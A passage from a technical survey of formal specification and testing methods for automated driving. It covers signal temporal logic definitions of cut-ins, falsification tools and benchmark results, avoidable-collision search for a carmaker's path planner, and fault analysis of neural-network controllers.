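| Reimann and colleagues, relaxed | RSS distance | 9,364 | 26,008 |

The paper finds its relaxed count of 9,364 cut-ins similar to the 7,219 of Schneider and colleagues, as expected since the two measure distance in similar ways. However, the relaxed formula also counts cars that enter the lane behind the subject vehicle, while both earlier studies counted only cars entering in front, so the literal count of 4,091 is the fairer comparison. For deceleration, Schneider and colleagues have low numbers because they required hard braking. The total of Zlocki and colleagues is close to the relaxed one, but they required the front car to brake continuously, so the two totals may not cover the same events.

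The same traffic contains from 144 to 9,364 cut-ins, depending on the definition. Writing the definitions as formulas lets readers see exactly why two counts differ, but it doesn't determine which definition a regulator should adopt.

### How formulas go wrong

The team's early formulas contained mistakes, although several members were logicians. At first the template had no safe-at-first clause. In Scenario 4, the subject vehicle must keep its lane and the front car must be slower until danger arises. If a recording began with the two cars already too close, both requirements were true immediately, without any check of lanes or speeds. Most of the disturbance formulas were trivially true on such recordings.

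Another mistake was an early definition of danger so loose that it matched many traces in which the other vehicle had little to do with the subject vehicle. The team found this with STL Debugger, a browser-based tool that project members had developed. Given a formula and a signal, the tool checks whether the formula and each of its parts are true. It can also generate a signal that satisfies a formula and animate it. For the loose definition, it generated an example with two cars so far apart that neither affected the other. The researchers then switched to the RSS distance.

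The same function helps users revise formulas. If a user asks for an example that satisfies the old formula but not the new one, the tool shows a situation that the change has excluded. A user could find the looseness in the cut-in formula similarly, by asking for a cut-in in which the lane change ends well before the danger.

Unlike recorded traffic, generated examples can be absurd. Sato, An and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications*, illustrate this with two cars in a single lane and the formula F[0,9] G[0,1] (gap ≤ 10). Without further conditions, the examples included cars that instantly jumped past each other or drove far above the speed limit. The team therefore limited the cars' speeds and required the rear car to stay behind the front one. They also required the rear car to keep accelerating until danger arose,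 because eight uneventful seconds at the start of an animation would bore users.

Examples also had to be generated quickly, since people will not explore a formula interactively if each example takes minutes. Older tools, which search by trial and error, suit complicated machines with simple requirements, but here the cars are simple and the formulas are complicated. Sato and colleagues instead turned the formula into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their program solves for the times when parts of the formula become true or false, instead of checking fixed time steps. It found examples for the seven ISO formulas in 0.2 to 9.9 seconds each. Breach, a widely used search tool, took 9 to 39 seconds for four of them and did not finish the other three within ten minutes.

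The new program limits how many such moments an example may contain. If it finds no example, the user can raise the limit and try again, but a failed search does not prove that none exists.

### Checking and drafting formulas automatically

Other researchers have developed checks that find errors in formulas without a person looking at examples. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes an early tool that warns users if a formula is always true, contains a redundant part or is satisfied for an irrelevant reason. *STLSat* (2026) presents a faster way to decide whether at least one signal can satisfy all the formulas in a set. If none can, the requirements contradict each other.

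A redundancy check would find a redundant option in the published formula for Scenario 4. One clause allows the other vehicle to start in the subject vehicle's lane or a neighbouring one, but another requires it to be in the subject vehicle's lane from the start until danger arises, so the neighbouring-lane option has no effect.

Language models can now write first drafts of these formulas. Drafting is harder in STL than in simpler logics because the formula needs the right signals, units and thresholds as well as the right logical structure. *ReasonSTL* (2026) observes that most earlier research on translating English into temporal logic avoided these numerical details.

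In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on turning English descriptions of common crash types into STL. A checker examined each draft, and a solver altered an existing traffic scene as little as possible to satisfy it. One of the checker's rules rejects a draft if its description of the threat is already true in the unaltered scene. This error is similar to the mistake that the safe-at-first clause corrected.

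The checker rejected 111 of 698 first drafts. These drafts led to 3 valid scenarios without correction and 15 after the models revised them in response to the error messages. Of the 698 attempts, 152 produced a valid scenario. In most failures, the draft passed the checker but the solver could not satisfy it. Typically, the draft had a car cross the subject vehicle's path but also confined that car to the subject vehicle's road. Automatic checks catch errors of form much more reliably than errors of meaning, and people still have to look for errors of meaning.

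Zeng and colleagues had better results with specifications from their own library. Of 204 generated scenarios that satisfied these formulas, 203 also passed independent checks that shared no code with the formulas. This is stronger evidence than the 100% precision on highD, because here the independent checks could have given a different result. The formulas were also strict, rejecting 81 of the 284 scenarios that passed the independent checks.

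Zeng and colleagues produced two of the four movements in ISO 34502, cut-ins and decelerations, from recorded traffic. They could produce the other two, cut-outs and fast approaches from behind, only in an artificial scene. One of their data sources contains motorway ramps, but the scenes they selected for the experiments did not, so neither study tested Scenarios 9 to 24 on real traffic.

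## Searching for inputs that break a requirement

Once a requirement is written as an STL formula, a computer can search for an input that makes a system violate it, which researchers call falsification. The search only requires running or simulating the system, so it also works on black boxes. A passed test alone gives no hint about what to try next, so falsification tools use robustness, a number that is positive when a run satisfies the formula, negative when it violates it, and further from zero when the margin is larger.

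### Robustness

The robustness of a formula follows from the robustness of its parts:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest value of φ in the time window |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest value of φ in the time window |

Suppose a requirement is that a car's speed stays below 120 for 30 seconds. The robustness of a run is then 120 minus its top speed in that time. Runs with top speeds of 90 and 115 both pass, with robustness values of 30 and 5, but the second is closer to a violation. A top speed of 125 violates the requirement and gives −5. This turns the search for a violation into a minimisation problem, in which the computer looks for the input with the lowest robustness and stops as soon as the value is negative.

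*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) uses the requirement that the speed must be above 20 km/h whenever the engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). This means that at every moment, the engine must be at 4,000 rpm or less, or the speed must be above 20 km/h. The robustness at one moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20, and the robustness of the run is the lowest of these values.

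The table shows three invented runs, for simplicity with only two moments each:

| Run | Time | rpm | Speed | 4,000 − rpm | Speed − 20 | Larger value | Robustness of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 s | 3,500 | 12 | 500 | −8 | 500 | |
| | 5 s | 4,200 | 45 | −200 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 2 s | 3,900 | 14 | 100 | −6 | 100 | |
| | 5 s | 4,300 | 46 | −300 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| C | 2 s | 4,100 | 16 | −100 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
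| | 5 s | 4,400 | 47 | −400 | 27 | 27 | |

Run C violates the requirement after two seconds, when the engine is fast and the car still slow.

### The falsification loop

A falsification tool works as follows:

1. It describes the input signal by a short list of numbers. For a 30-second run, it might hold the throttle and brake constant in each of five six-second pieces, which gives ten numbers.
2. It simulates the system with this input.
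3. It computes the robustness of the resulting run.
4. If the robustness is negative, it reports the input as a counterexample. Otherwise an optimiser uses the results so far to propose an input that should score lower, and the tool returns to step 2. It gives up when it reaches a limit on time or simulations.

This loop predates the work of Hasuo's team, and tools such as Breach already offered several optimisers for step 4. CMA-ES, which the team found to work best, keeps a group of candidate inputs and generates new ones near the most successful. Simulated annealing keeps a single candidate and changes it at random.

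Simulation usually takes most of the search time. Waga (2020) notes in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* that simulators of self-driving cars run at roughly real-time speed, so each run takes at least several seconds.

The project's researchers mostly tested their improvements on a standard model of an automatic transmission. The model takes throttle and brake as inputs and computes the car's speed, engine revolutions and gear. It has no perception, planner or learned component, so the results are useful for comparing search methods but provide little evidence of how often automated driving systems fail.

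### Local minima and tree search

An optimiser can get stuck at an input where every small change raises the robustness, although a violation exists elsewhere. For example, a requirement might say that the speed either stays below 100 for the first 29 seconds or stays above 65 during the last second. To violate it, the car must first reach 100 and then brake to 65 or less. If the search has settled on inputs that keep the car slow, it must lose progress towards violating the second condition to make progress towards violating the first.

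*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) splits the search into two layers. The upper layer uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from Go-playing programs, to choose a rough range for the input in each time interval. The lower layer uses an ordinary optimiser to search for exact values within those ranges.

For the transmission, the researchers divided the run into five pieces, the throttle range into three parts and the brake range into five. Each piece therefore has 15 possible regions, such as high throttle with little braking. A path through the tree fixes a region for the first piece, then the second, and so on. The complete tree has 813,616 nodes, but the search visits at most 40.

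At each step, the search moves down the tree to a node with an untried region and adds a child node for that region. The optimiser then runs for 5 to 15 seconds to find the lowest robustness it can, with the earlier pieces confined to the regions chosen so far and the later pieces free to vary. The result becomes the new node's value, and each node above it takes the lowest value among its children.

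When all regions below a node have been tried, the search picks the one with the highest score

(1 − R/R_max) + c √(2 ln N / n).

R is the lowest robustness found through that region, and R_max is the highest such value in the tree. N counts visits to the node and n counts visits to the region. The first term favours regions that have produced low robustness, and the second favours rarely visited regions. A larger c means more exploration. If the search finds no violation in this phase, the optimiser spends up to 300 more seconds searching the most promising sequence of regions.

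The researchers compared this method with Breach and with uniform random sampling on the transmission, a fuel controller and a simulated robot. They ran each combination ten times. The table shows how many runs succeeded with CMA-ES as the optimiser and, in brackets, the average time of the successful runs.

| Requirement | Random | Breach | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | 10 (109 s) | 10 (22 s) | 10 (16 s) |
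| Speed is at least 20 in third gear | 10 (289 s) | 6 (30 s) | 10 (109 s) |
| Speed does not stay between 53 and 57 | 1 (301 s) | 10 (194 s) | 10 (697 s) |
| Speed stays below 100, or above 65 at the end | 0 | 4 (209 s) | 7 (787 s) |
| Revolutions do not drop suddenly | 0 | 3 (76 s) | 9 (384 s) |
| Fuel mixture stays within 5% of target | 6 (279 s) | 10 (112 s) | 10 (182 s) |
| Fuel mixture is never more than 1% off for 4 s | 10 (243 s) | 3 (256 s) | 7 (337 s) |
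| Robot does not reach its destination | 4 (409 s) | 10 (120 s) | 10 (338 s) |

Tree search succeeded in 73 of 80 runs, against 56 for Breach and 41 for random sampling. It usually took longer than Breach, and random sampling beat both on one of the fuel requirements. The gain was larger with a weaker optimiser, a version of the Nelder–Mead method, which explores little. With this optimiser, Breach never succeeded on five of the eight requirements, while tree search succeeded at least twice on each. However, Zhang and colleagues chose settings that gave good results on these same requirements, so the advantage on new ones may be smaller.

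### The scale problem and the bandit method

In the example with engine revolutions, run B comes closer to a violation than run A. After two seconds, it needs only 100 more rpm, while run A needs 500. But run B's robustness is higher, at 26 against 25, so an optimiser would treat run B as worse. The formula compares revolutions with kilometres per hour as if they were the same unit, and the larger numbers hide the smaller ones. Researchers call this the scale problem. Measuring in revolutions per hour would make it worse, since the 100 would become 6,000.

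The 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues avoids the comparison by working on one half of the requirement at a time. When working on the revolutions, the method uses only moments when the speed is already 20 or less, and takes the lowest value of 4,000 − rpm among them. This gives 500 for run A, 100 for run B and −100 for run C, so run B now counts as progress. Changing the unit multiplies all three values by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

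The method must also decide which half of the requirement to work on. This resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide plays between testing machines and using the best one so far. Here each half is a machine, and its reward is the relative fall in robustness, (first value − latest value) / first value. A fall from 500 to 100 gives a reward of 0.8, whatever the unit. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, adds a bonus for the half that the search has tried less often.

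For "always φ and ψ", violating either half breaks the requirement, so the two searches can run separately. For "always φ or ψ", both halves must fail at the same moment. The method then relies on each half being fairly easy to violate on its own, because otherwise it has no moments to examine.

The researchers made 60 requirements by varying the thresholds in 11 formulas, and ran the search 30 times on each requirement. The models were the transmission, the fuel controller and a magnet held in the air by a neural-network controller. For all 11 formulas, the UCB1 version succeeded more often than Breach on average and took less time. The smallest improvement was from 29.4 to 30 successes out of 30, on an easy formula, and the largest was from 14.1 to 28.2, on a hard one.

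They then changed the unit of speed in the hard formula, which requires the speed and the revolutions both to stay below a limit:

| Speed multiplied by | Breach: successes out of 30 | Breach: average time | Bandit: successes out of 30 | Bandit: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 102 s | 29.4 | 86 s |
| 1 | 11.2 | 423 s | 28.0 | 115 s |
| 10 | 0.4 | 593 s | 27.6 | 124 s |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 597 s | 28.0 | 112 s |

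The car is the same in every row. Breach does as well as the bandit method when the unit happens to suit the problem, and almost always fails otherwise. This is the clearest result of the three methods because the experiment isolates the unit as the cause of the failures.

The bandit method only handles formulas with two halves under a single "always". ForeSee, a tool project members published in 2021, extends the idea to more complicated formulas. It uses tree search to choose which parts of the formula to work on, and the CMA-ES optimization algorithm to find the input.

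### Flat robustness and black-box checking

Robustness cannot guide the search if it stays the same when the input changes. In the requirement on third gear, for example, robustness does not show whether a car in another gear is getting closer to third, because a gear is either engaged or not. Waga observed that CMA-ES stops early in such cases, as if no better input existed.

His tool, FalCAuN, instead builds a simplified copy of the system and searches that. The copy is a Mealy machine, a finite set of states with rules that give the output and next state for each input. To make this possible, FalCAuN allows only a few input values. In the 2020 experiments, the throttle was at 0 or 100 and the brake at 0 or 325. FalCAuN also replaces the exact output with a record of which inequalities in the requirement are true.

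FalCAuN first learns a Mealy machine from simulations of the system. A model checker, a program that examines all behaviours of a finite machine, then looks for a violation in it:

- If it finds one, FalCAuN tries the same input on the real system. Either the violation is genuine, or the copy is wrong and FalCAuN corrects it.
- If it finds none, FalCAuN looks for an input on which the copy and the system behave differently. It concentrates on inputs with low robustness, since a violation that the copy lacks would be such a difference. If it finds a difference, it corrects the copy and starts again.

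The copy does not depend on any one requirement, so FalCAuN can reuse it for many. This helps engineers who do not yet know the right threshold and want to try several. Waga tested groups of similar requirements on the transmission, ten times each. The table shows the average number violated and the time taken when a genetic algorithm guided the search for differences.

| Group | Size | Breach | FalCAuN |
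|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 9 | 9.0 (12 min) | 9.0 (69 min) |
| Minimum speed in third gear | 5 | 2.0 (0.2 min) | 4.9 (74 min) |
| Speed stays low, or is high at the end | 9 | 2.6 (22 min) | 6.9 (163 min) |
| No sudden drop in revolutions | 6 | 3.0 (6 min) | 6.0 (134 min) |
| No quick change out of a new gear | 12 | 9.0 (0.4 min) | 12.0 (1.8 min) |
| Limits on acceleration | 36 | 31.0 (36 min) | 31.0 (8 min) |

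FalCAuN found at least as many violations as Breach in every group, but often took much longer. Its time limit was four hours per group, while Breach had 15 minutes per requirement. Sharing the copy between requirements saved time on the acceleration limits. When that group grew from 2 to 18 requirements, FalCAuN's time stayed at about 3 minutes, while Breach's rose from 3 minutes to 12.

Although the method is named for robustness, much of its gain must come from the learned copy and the small set of extreme inputs, because a version that looked for differences at random did equally well on third gear, revolutions and gear changes. The copies were also rough. When Waga used finished copies to look for violations of four new requirements, 5 of the 34 candidates were real, and most of the others were near misses.

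### Unrealistic inputs

A search may also return a violation that could never happen in use. The transmission benchmark lets the tool apply full throttle and full brake together, which few drivers would do. Engineers can add conditions to exclude such inputs, but only if they anticipate the inputs.

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) describes a deeper problem for cars with cameras. A tool can choose a throttle signal freely, but not a series of camera images, because each image depends on where the car has just driven. The paper proposes searching over environments, such as arrangements of obstacles, and letting a simulator produce the sensor readings. Its method changes one part of an environment at a time and recomputes only the affected part of the run. It did better than the alternatives tested on a simulated car with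 a neural-network controller. The project's search for avoidable crashes by Mazda's planner also varied the traffic situation rather than changing the planner's inputs directly.

### Recent comparisons

Developers have compared their falsification tools every year since 2017 in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. The 2026 competition included eight tools, among them ForeSee and FalCAuN. Each tool had ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) names no winner because the tools have different strengths and few were tested on every benchmark.

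Many of the benchmarks are easy. With a fixed input format, random sampling found a violation in all ten runs for about half of the 29 requirements. The tools' results differ more on the harder benchmarks. For example, random sampling never made the transmission model exceed a speed of 120 within 20 seconds, while ForeSee did so in eight of ten runs, after 473 simulations on average.

Two newcomers did better on this requirement. CRLFal succeeded every time, after 31 simulations on average. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Akazaki, Liu and colleagues, 2018) had shown the advantage of choosing each input while the simulation is running. On a similar speed limit, one of the paper's two learning methods succeeded in all 20 attempts, while simulated annealing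 and another standard optimiser failed every time. CRLFal adds a reward for each action's contribution to a violation, which it computes with a monitoring method that Hasuo and colleagues published in 2024.

The other newcomer, GLLMPro, uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. In all ten runs, its first simulation exceeded the speed limit. The prompt includes the requirement and the names of the signals, so full throttle without braking is an obvious guess. General knowledge helps less when the answer is not obvious. On one requirement for a line of five cars, GLLMPro succeeded in seven of ten runs, after an average of 251 simulations, whereas random sampling succeeded in all ten, after an average of 37. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a paper from September 2026, tests the same approach on the 2025 benchmarks.

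The organisers also replay the reported inputs to check that they cause violations. They could not confirm some of FalCAuN's results, partly because the tool does not account for a signal's values between samples.

### What a failed search shows

A failed search does not prove that no violation exists, only that the tool found none among the inputs it tried. Akazaki and colleagues considered a failed search some evidence that a system is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on the method and its settings. For one requirement in the 2018 tree-search experiments, all three optimisers failed in every run when the input had three pieces, but each found a violation in four to eight runs out of ten when it had five.

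Part-X, a method in the 2026 competition report, estimates what share of all possible inputs would cause a violation, with 95% confidence bounds. For one requirement on the line of cars, it found no violation and put both bounds at zero. CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations of the same requirement in eight of ten runs, and the organisers confirmed the results. On another requirement, Part-X found violations in all ten runs and still reported bounds of zero. The share of inputs that cause a violation can be too small to show up in the estimate, even when a good search finds such inputs regularly.

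Black-box checking can in principle prove that a system meets a requirement. If engineers know the maximum number of states the system can have, a systematic test can establish that the learned copy matches the system exactly. Waga points out that this assumption fails for most physical systems, so FalCAuN may be wrong when it reports that a requirement holds.

One of the competition's benchmarks is a steam condenser whose neural-network controller must keep the pressure within a narrow range. None of the tools that tried it in 2026 found a violation. The controller may be correct, or violations may be too rare for these tools to find.

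## Testing a carmaker's path planner

Ishikawa's group used automatic search to test Mazda's prototype planner in a simulator with other vehicles. Each run gets a score, as in robustness-guided search, but the input is a whole traffic situation and failure is much harder to define.

### How the planner chooses a path

In *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner*, Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019) describe how the planner chooses a path. At every time step, it lists short paths, each covering the next few seconds, from the front of the car to a grid of points ahead. It scores each path on safety, the car's physical limits, traffic rules and comfort, and follows the best-scoring one until the next time step.

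The study covered six adjustable weights in the planner. One multiplies the greatest sideways acceleration along the path. The other five are fixed penalties, which the planner adds if a path exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration, speed, forward acceleration, braking or curvature.

The weights determine which manoeuvre the planner chooses. In an invented example, a parked van blocks part of the lane, and the planner can either swerve around it, with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, or brake hard behind it. If the multiplier on sideways acceleration is 10 and the braking penalty is 50, the penalty for swerving is 40 and the planner swerves. With a multiplier of 15, the penalty for swerving is 60 and the planner brakes. Because the planner looks only a few seconds ahead, it may choose a swerve that puts the car in the way of a vehicle that arrives later.

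### Which crashes count as faults

A simulated crash does not prove that the planner made a mistake. If another car pulls out two metres ahead, no planner can stop in time. A car can also drive badly without hitting anything, as Laurent and colleagues point out. Testers therefore lack a reliable rule for telling a pass from a fail, which is known in software testing as the oracle problem.

NII argued in 2020 that limiting the search to realistic traffic is difficult because nobody can write down every criterion for what is realistic, and that strict limits would also exclude the rough driving that cars meet on real roads.

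*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) defines a collision as avoidable if the same planner, with different weights, gets through the same scenario without colliding. Applying this definition needs no expert judgement. Ishikawa explained that it replaces the question of whether the car was at fault, which nobody can fully specify, with the simpler question of whether the car had an easy way to avoid the crash.

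They used genetic algorithms to find such collisions. A genetic algorithm starts with a group of random candidates, keeps the best ones, and produces new candidates by combining and slightly altering them. They compared two ways of using it:

- The sequential approach, based on industrial practice, evolves the traffic scenario until the planner crashes. A separate search then looks for weights that avoid this crash.
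- The combined approach evolves scenarios and weights together. It looks for scenarios that are much more dangerous with the original weights than with the alternative ones, while keeping the two sets of weights as similar as possible.

The combined approach found more avoidable collisions, including in cases where the sequential approach found none. The sequential approach tends to waste its first search on crashes so severe that no choice of weights can prevent them. The team also worked with the Technical University of Munich to confine the search to particular situations, such as overtaking or passing parked vehicles, and found crashes in each that clearly needed attention.

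### Problems with the definition

The definition can wrongly classify a crash as avoidable or unavoidable. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, object that a crash may result from faults in the planner's logic, in perception or in control. Changing the weights may not fix such a fault, so the definition would classify the crash as unavoidable even if a better system could have prevented it. The definition also applies only to planners with adjustable weights.

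The opposite mistake comes from hindsight, because the search chooses the alternative weights after trying them against the same traffic. Suppose a car runs a red light and hits the subject vehicle from the side. With slightly gentler acceleration, the subject vehicle might have reached the junction a second later and avoided the crash. The crash would then count as avoidable, although the planner had no reason to arrive later. Keeping the change in weights small does not solve this, because even a small change can shift the timing enough.

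Tran and colleagues instead compare the system with a simulated careful driver, a model from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. Once this driver notices a hazard, it takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to apply the brakes. They count a crash as avoidable if the careful driver would have prevented it in the same traffic. The test works for any driving system and depends less on lucky timing, because the simulated driver brakes only in response to a hazard it has noticed. But this driver never steers out of the way, so the test misses crashes that only steering could prevent.

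This definition is more useful for learned components. The researchers tested it in scenarios where an oncoming car makes a U-turn or swerves around an obstacle. They found weaknesses in six learned systems and avoidable crashes by Autoware, an open-source driving system used in some commercial taxis and buses.

### Behaviour that tests rarely trigger

A planner can also pass many tests because none of them required a difficult decision. Laurent and colleagues proposed weight coverage to measure this. A scenario covers a weight if some other value of that weight would change the car's path. If a weight is irrelevant in a scenario, changing it shifts every candidate path's score by the same amount, so the planner still chooses the same path.

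Testing every possible value is impossible, so the researchers multiplied each weight in turn by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 10. With six weights, this gives 42 altered planners. They compared each altered planner's path with the original planner's path, using the car's position, its smallest distance from other objects or its greatest acceleration. In preliminary experiments with hand-designed scenarios, some weights were easier to cover because the situations they concern arise more often. Complicated scenarios covered more weights than simple ones. If none of the seven changes affects the path, the weight may still matter at an untested value.

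*Targeting Patterns of Driving Characteristics in Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a method that searches for unusual driving, deliberately including safe journeys as well as near-crashes. An engineer names a characteristic, such as strong acceleration or high curvature, and the method looks for a scenario in which the planner's path requires it for as long as possible. It can also target two characteristics, at the same time or separately. Engineers then judge whether the planner's decisions make sense.

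In random simulation, the Mazda planner mostly drove normally. The search produced most of the unusual behaviours the team wanted, according to NII's Japanese announcement. For a right turn at a junction without traffic lights, the search found cases where the car braked hard and then accelerated hard. The Japanese announcement reports heavy steering combined with hard braking, while the English one reports it combined with strong acceleration.

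### Several violations at once

Two crashes in similar traffic can have different causes. *Targeting Requirements Violations of Autonomous Driving Systems by Dynamic Evolutionary Search* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car turning right while another vehicle crosses its path. If the other vehicle is fast, the turning car brakes hard but cannot stop in time. If the other vehicle is slightly slower, the turning car exceeds the speed limit to get through first, but still collides. The second crash is more useful to an engineer, because slowing down might have prevented it.

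They therefore searched for combinations of violations. The planner had seven requirements:

- no impossible steering angles
- a safe distance from other objects
- obeying the speed limit
- stopping at red lights
- keeping to the correct lane
- no excessive changes in speed
- no excessive changes in acceleration

Each requirement is either met or violated, so there are 2⁷ = 128 patterns, including the one with no violations. Some may be impossible in a given situation, and the search should not spend long on them.

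The method ranks the patterns by severity and first searches for a scenario that violates every requirement. After each round, it chooses a new target based on severity and an estimate of how likely the pattern is to occur. It raises this estimate for milder versions of a pattern it has found, meaning those with some of the same violations and no others, and lowers it for milder versions of a pattern it has searched for without success. This rule is a heuristic, since a milder pattern may be easy to produce even when the severe one is impossible.

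Luo and colleagues tested an overtaking situation with 15 adjustable quantities, such as the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and a right turn with 12. They ran their method and random simulation ten times each, with 20,000 scenarios per run. The table shows the average number of patterns found. Each of the first four rows has 32 possible patterns, because each of the other five requirements may be met or violated.

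| Steering and distance | Overtaking: random | Overtaking: search | Right turn: random | Right turn: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both requirements violated | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Only steering violated | 0.4 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Only distance violated | 2.7 | 11.3 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Neither violated | 8.6 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| All patterns | 11.8 | 30.7 | 21.2 | 28.8 |

The search helped most in overtaking, where random simulation almost never produced the most severe patterns. Much of the gain came from changing the target during the search. In overtaking, a version that always targeted violations of everything found 18.8 patterns, while one that worked down the severity ranking without estimating likelihood found 26.0. The extra computation took minutes, compared with more than ten hours of simulation. The search still finished sooner than random testing because it caused more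 crashes, which end a simulation early.

The severity ranking puts impossible steering above an unsafe distance. According to NII's *Automated Technique to Efficiently Discover Severe Problems in Automated Driving Systems* (2021), crashes are commonly treated as the most severe problem. A different order would change which patterns the search looks for first. The method does not check whether a crash was avoidable, although every simulation must start with a safe distance between the vehicles and enough time to react to the traffic light.

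### Explaining and repairing a crash

The combined search for avoidable collisions already provides a simple explanation of a crash. It returns a scenario and a set of weights, similar to the original, that prevents the crash. The difference between the two sets shows which changes were enough to prevent it. In the example with the parked van, the explanation might be that the planner penalized swerving too little. Other changes might have worked equally well, so this does not prove that the original weight was wrong.

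The project also studied the weights separately. In 2020, Xiao-Yi Zhang, Arcaini, Ishikawa and Liu published a study of how the planner's configurations affect collision avoidance, which NII presents as a technique for explaining crashes. Arcaini, Ishikawa and Zhang (2022) make the scenario easier to understand by removing vehicles and other elements until they have the smallest scenario that still produces the same failure.

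Luo and colleagues examined one right-turn crash. The car accelerated towards the junction and reached 16.82 metres per second, just above the speed limit of 16.67 (60 km/h). It then braked and steered sharply to avoid a vehicle from the left, exceeded the curvature limit and hit a vehicle from the right. The researchers suspected that the planner was not sensitive enough to speeding and added a penalty for paths that exceeded the speed limit. With the modified planner, the car reached only 15.9 metres per second in the same scenario, waited in another lane for the vehicle from the right to pass, and met all seven requirements.

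This repair is less convincing as an explanation of the crash. The car had exceeded the limit by less than 1%, which can hardly have caused the crash by itself. The new penalty may have worked because it changed the car's timing at the junction. Luo and colleagues report the result for only this scenario, so it is unclear whether the penalty would help in others. It might even do harm, for example by making the car take longer to overtake.

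The weights from the avoidable-collision search have the same weakness. NII acknowledged in 2020 that each set was made for one crash and could not serve as a general repair. Calò and colleagues then extended the search to several crashes at once. Each candidate combines several scenarios with one set of new weights, and the search favours weights that reduce the danger in every scenario while staying close to the originals. A repair found this way is less likely to fit only one case, but it is not guaranteed to be safe in scenarios outside the search, so engineers would have to repeat their earlier tests after every repair.

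Because a single set of weights may not suit all traffic, the project also built a version of the planner that changes its weights during the drive according to the car's surroundings. This version, like Koopman's proposal to switch safe distances with road conditions, depends on the car recognising its situation correctly. It is also harder to test, because changing weights in the middle of a manoeuvre can produce behaviour that neither set would produce alone.

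### From the simulator to the road

All these experiments took place in simulation, where the other vehicles followed courses fixed by their starting conditions and did not react to the subject vehicle. A real driver might brake for a car that turns too late, so some simulated crashes would not happen on the road. Real drivers might also react badly and cause crashes that the simulator cannot produce.

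Complex simulators can also give different results for the same input, so a crash may disappear when engineers repeat the run. Repeating every run many times takes a lot of computing time. In *Generating Intended Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues suggest averaging each result with those of similar scenarios, giving the most similar ones more weight. They found that this gives a more representative value without extra simulations. But averaging may hide a crash that occurs only with very precise timing, which is the kind random testing is most likely to miss.

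Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one planner, a research prototype, in two situations that people had to choose in advance. The team also applied search to lane keeping, using a tool called Frenetic that generates roads meant to make the car leave its lane. In a 2021 competition, Frenetic was among the best tools at finding failures and produced the most varied tests.

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), from the University of Tokyo, the driving-software company TIER IV and other institutions, questions how such searches measure progress and criticises their usual focus on scenarios that are already close to a crash. It proposes a two-stage search that uses conflicts between vehicles as a step towards collisions.

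A learned planner has no short list of cost weights to adjust, so repairing one requires other methods.

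## Finding and repairing faults in neural-network controllers

When Mazda's planner makes a mistake, an engineer can look for a cost weight, such as the braking penalty, that might explain it. A neural-network controller also has weights, but none of them stands for a driving consideration. Researchers at Kyushu University and NII developed methods to search for faults in such controllers, trace them to parts of the network and change the weights there. Hasuo worked on the search method, but the repair work belongs mainly to Ishikawa's separate project, Engineerable AI (eAI).

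### What changes when the controller is a network

Many of the experiments use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind another. At each time step, the network receives the positions and speeds of the two cars and outputs an acceleration. The network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

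In an ordinary program, engineers can read the rule for braking and check which lines of code their tests run. A neural network performs the same arithmetic in every test, so a single test runs all the code. Large weights can also make its output change sharply with a small change in input. It might, for example, accelerate gently at a gap of 40.2 metres and brake hard at 40.0, so a test at one gap is weak evidence about the other.

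These networks have no memory, but their earlier commands affect the car's speed and position, which they receive as their next input. If the gap becomes too small after 20 seconds, the cause may be weak braking at 17 seconds. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, point out that a single command therefore can't be marked right or wrong the way an image's label can. They judge the controller indirectly by checking whether the whole car satisfies an STL formula.

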